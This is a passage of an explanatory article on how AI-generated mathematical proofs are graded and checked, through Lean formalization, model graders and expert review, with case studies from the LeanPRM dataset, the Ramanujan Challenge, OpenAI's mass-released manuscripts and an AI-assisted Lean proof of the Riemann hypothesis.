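3. If Lean rejects a step, a second model decides whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. It may repair faulty syntax once. If the whole proof compiles, the second model checks that the sentences match the code.
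4. Steps before the first mathematical error get the label "correct". The faulty step and everything after it get the label "incorrect".

In one six-step example from group theory, step 5 contains the unjustified claim that a certain operation leaves an element unchanged. Steps 1 to 4 therefore count as correct, and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect.

The full collection has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labeled steps. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to grade proofs from the prose alone. Lean is needed to make the training data, but the trained model can grade a proof without a Lean translation.

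For a proof that contains an error, the training reward is

$$0.7\,R_cR_i+0.3\,V,$$

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares prevents an easy trick. A model that called every step correct would have R_i = 0 and earn nothing for its step labels. In the group theory example, a model that flagged only step 6 would have R_c = 1 and R_i = 0.5, for a total reward of 0.65.

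The table compares the resulting model with the same model before training and with a version trained on PRM800K, an older collection of human step labels. The LeanPRM-Bench score is the percentage of proofs in which the model labels every step correctly. The other two columns give balanced accuracy.

| Grader | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
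| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7 to 80.3 | 81.0 to 86.0 | 80.7 to 85.4 |

The rise from 48.2 to 74.7 partly reflects training on the same kind of proof, since the test and training data come from the same procedure and family of models. The gains on the other two sets are better evidence that the grader learned something general. The version trained on human labels did better on a fourth set, ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions, with 83.0 against 74.9.

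The trained model is still weak at judging olympiad proofs. When it chose one of 16 proofs of the same problem from IMO-GradingBench, the chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Lean's acceptances were therefore far more reliable than its rejections, even though a second model had already tried to sort out the failures caused by the code.

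Many of the doubtful rejections came from proofs in which the model had misapplied a Mathlib theorem, rewritten an expression in the wrong direction or used a tactic that could not finish the goal. The researchers removed all 2,373 proofs whose first error was of this kind, but some wrong labels probably remain. In each of the two largest groups they kept, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. These groups make up about half of the remaining proofs labelled incorrect, so if the judge is right, at least a fifth of those remaining proofs have a sound step marked as their first error. This is a rough estimate, because the judge is also a model and may have missed real mistakes.

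### The Ramanujan Challenge

Contest problems have official solutions, which makes their proofs easier to grade than research. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, tested graders on something closer to research. Its organizers published ten problems about formulas for constants such as π and e. They had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Anyone can check the formulas numerically to many digits, so there was little doubt they were true. The graders had to decide whether a submission proved them.

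*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants sent 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of prose and over a million lines of code. After older versions were removed, 137 submissions addressed the eight questions with known proofs. Experts judged 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. Of the 120 submissions that included code, 25 had code that amounted to a complete proof, all in Lean.

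For five of the eight questions, the first correct solution came with a correct Lean proof. The organizers had to rely on expert reading for questions 3, 6 and 7, and would have rejected the first correct solutions to these if they had accepted only Lean proofs. Across all submissions, more than twice as many had a correct written proof as had correct code.

Including Lean code did not guarantee correctness either. Some submissions assumed important statements as axioms or left them as `sorry`, and the experts judged none of that code correct. Among the other submissions with Lean, 58% had correct code. The rest could fail because the code did not compile, proved only part of the result or used definitions that did not match the problem.

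The conjectures show most clearly what Lean can add. One participant submitted a complete Lean proof of the first conjecture, and the experts confirmed it. Several written proofs of the same conjecture were judged only "likely correct", after discussion with the person who had posed it. Of the three other Lean submissions, two did not state the conjecture properly and one proved only partial results.

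Sorani and colleagues also tested three smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, as graders. The models chose among the same three grades as the experts. They agreed with the experts 66% of the time on written proofs and 54% of the time on code, where a grader that always answered "partial" would have done at least as well.

Among submissions that the experts had not accepted as fully correct, the models accepted about 12% of the written proofs and about 30% of the code. They did worse on code even though a computer can run it. Running the code does not show whether it covers the whole theorem, and many of the code submissions verified only some of the steps.

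The researchers then gave the models more help. A program ran the Python code, compiled the Lean code and listed any gaps or extra axioms. Each model summarized the prose and the code separately and compared the summaries before giving a verdict. This halved the rate at which the models wrongly accepted code, to about 15%, and reduced the rate for written proofs to about 8%. But the share of correct written proofs that they marked down rose from 28% to 36%.

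The experts' verdicts are an imperfect standard because only one person graded each part of a submission. The experts also used OpenAI's Codex to check derivations, and they read the models' summaries before judging prose and non-Lean code. For Lean, they skipped the summaries, since it was quicker to check that the code compiled, had no gaps and used the right definitions.

### What does each kind of check cost?

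Using a model is the cheapest way to grade a written proof. Dekoninck and colleagues paid $118 for GPT-5 to grade the 292 test proofs, or at most 40 cents per reading. Qwen3-235B cost under $4 in total and agreed with the human label on 81.8% of the proofs. Grading the whole corpus by hand took 13 people four weeks, at about 15 gradings per person per day.

Finding a formal proof usually costs more than reading a written one. The agents with full scores on PutnamBench spent between $0.17 and $74 per problem. Once a Lean proof exists, checking it takes little computing time, and no expert has to read the argument. A person still has to check the formal statement, which took about ten minutes per problem when PutnamBench's creators reviewed their own statements.

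Research takes more resources to grade by any method. Sorani and colleagues report using about 1.36 billion tokens of large Claude and GPT models, not counting their tests of the smaller graders. That is about eight million tokens for each submission they kept, almost twice what AxProverBase used to attempt a PutnamBench problem. The human reviewers' own Codex sessions used over a third of the tokens, so even the expert reading required considerable computation.

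### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI changed how it checks machine-written research within a year. For some of its answers to First Proof's original questions, ChatGPT helped verify the drafts and people chose the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. In August 2026 the company published ten results on open problems, each with a Lean certificate, The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports. The written versions fill 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader could confirm the results by checking the formal statements and their definitions, and rely on Lean to check the proofs.

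The release of 6 October was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Xena later found Lean code with about 45% of the papers. The two figures count different things, and OpenAI had promised to add formal versions as it obtained them. More than half of the release therefore depended on models and human readers for checking, at least at first. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI warned in its notes that results without a formal version might contain errors.

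One such error, a wrong sign, led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

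The three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proof. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the argument at the step with the wrong sign. A valid formal proof using a different argument would have given OpenAI a reason to correct the papers instead of withdrawing them. However, a formal proof of the wrong statement could have existed despite the error.

The 17 known cases are about 2% of the manuscripts. This is a minimum, because few people could have read much of the release in four days. Few reported errors may mean that the proofs are good, or only that nobody has examined them yet.

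The results with Lean certificates also needed human review. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this takes much less work than reading the proofs, but the more than 150 certificates cover many areas of mathematics, so it still requires specialists who also understand Lean.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time per result. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. Paying an expert to spend a few days refereeing one of these papers could easily cost more.

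### A proof too long to read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof. Claude's attempts to write one filled over 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it inappropriate to post them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

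A human referee could not have graded this proof in the ordinary way, because reading it once at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. A model could process it faster, but even a tiny error rate per page would make its overall verdict unreliable. Lean experts expected to finish an independent check of the code within hours.

They still had something to read. The hypothesis concerns the points at which the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. With Mathlib's definition of that function, one can write the statement in a single line:

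`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1/2`

In words, every zero has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A reader has to confirm that the final theorem states this, that its definitions are standard and that the proof uses no extra axioms. Alpöge released the code as a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar claim about a wider family of functions, so the reader has more definitions to check.

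If Lean accepts the code, this reading is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but not why it is true. Quanta Magazine expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone fully understood it. Alpöge published it before mastering all the mathematics around it, and he thinks others will simplify it greatly.

At Axiom Math, the prover routinely produces the Lean proof first, and human mathematicians then write an explanation for publication, according to Axios. The mathematicians no longer have to decide whether the theorem is true, but readers still have to judge whether the explanation matches the proof that Lean accepted.
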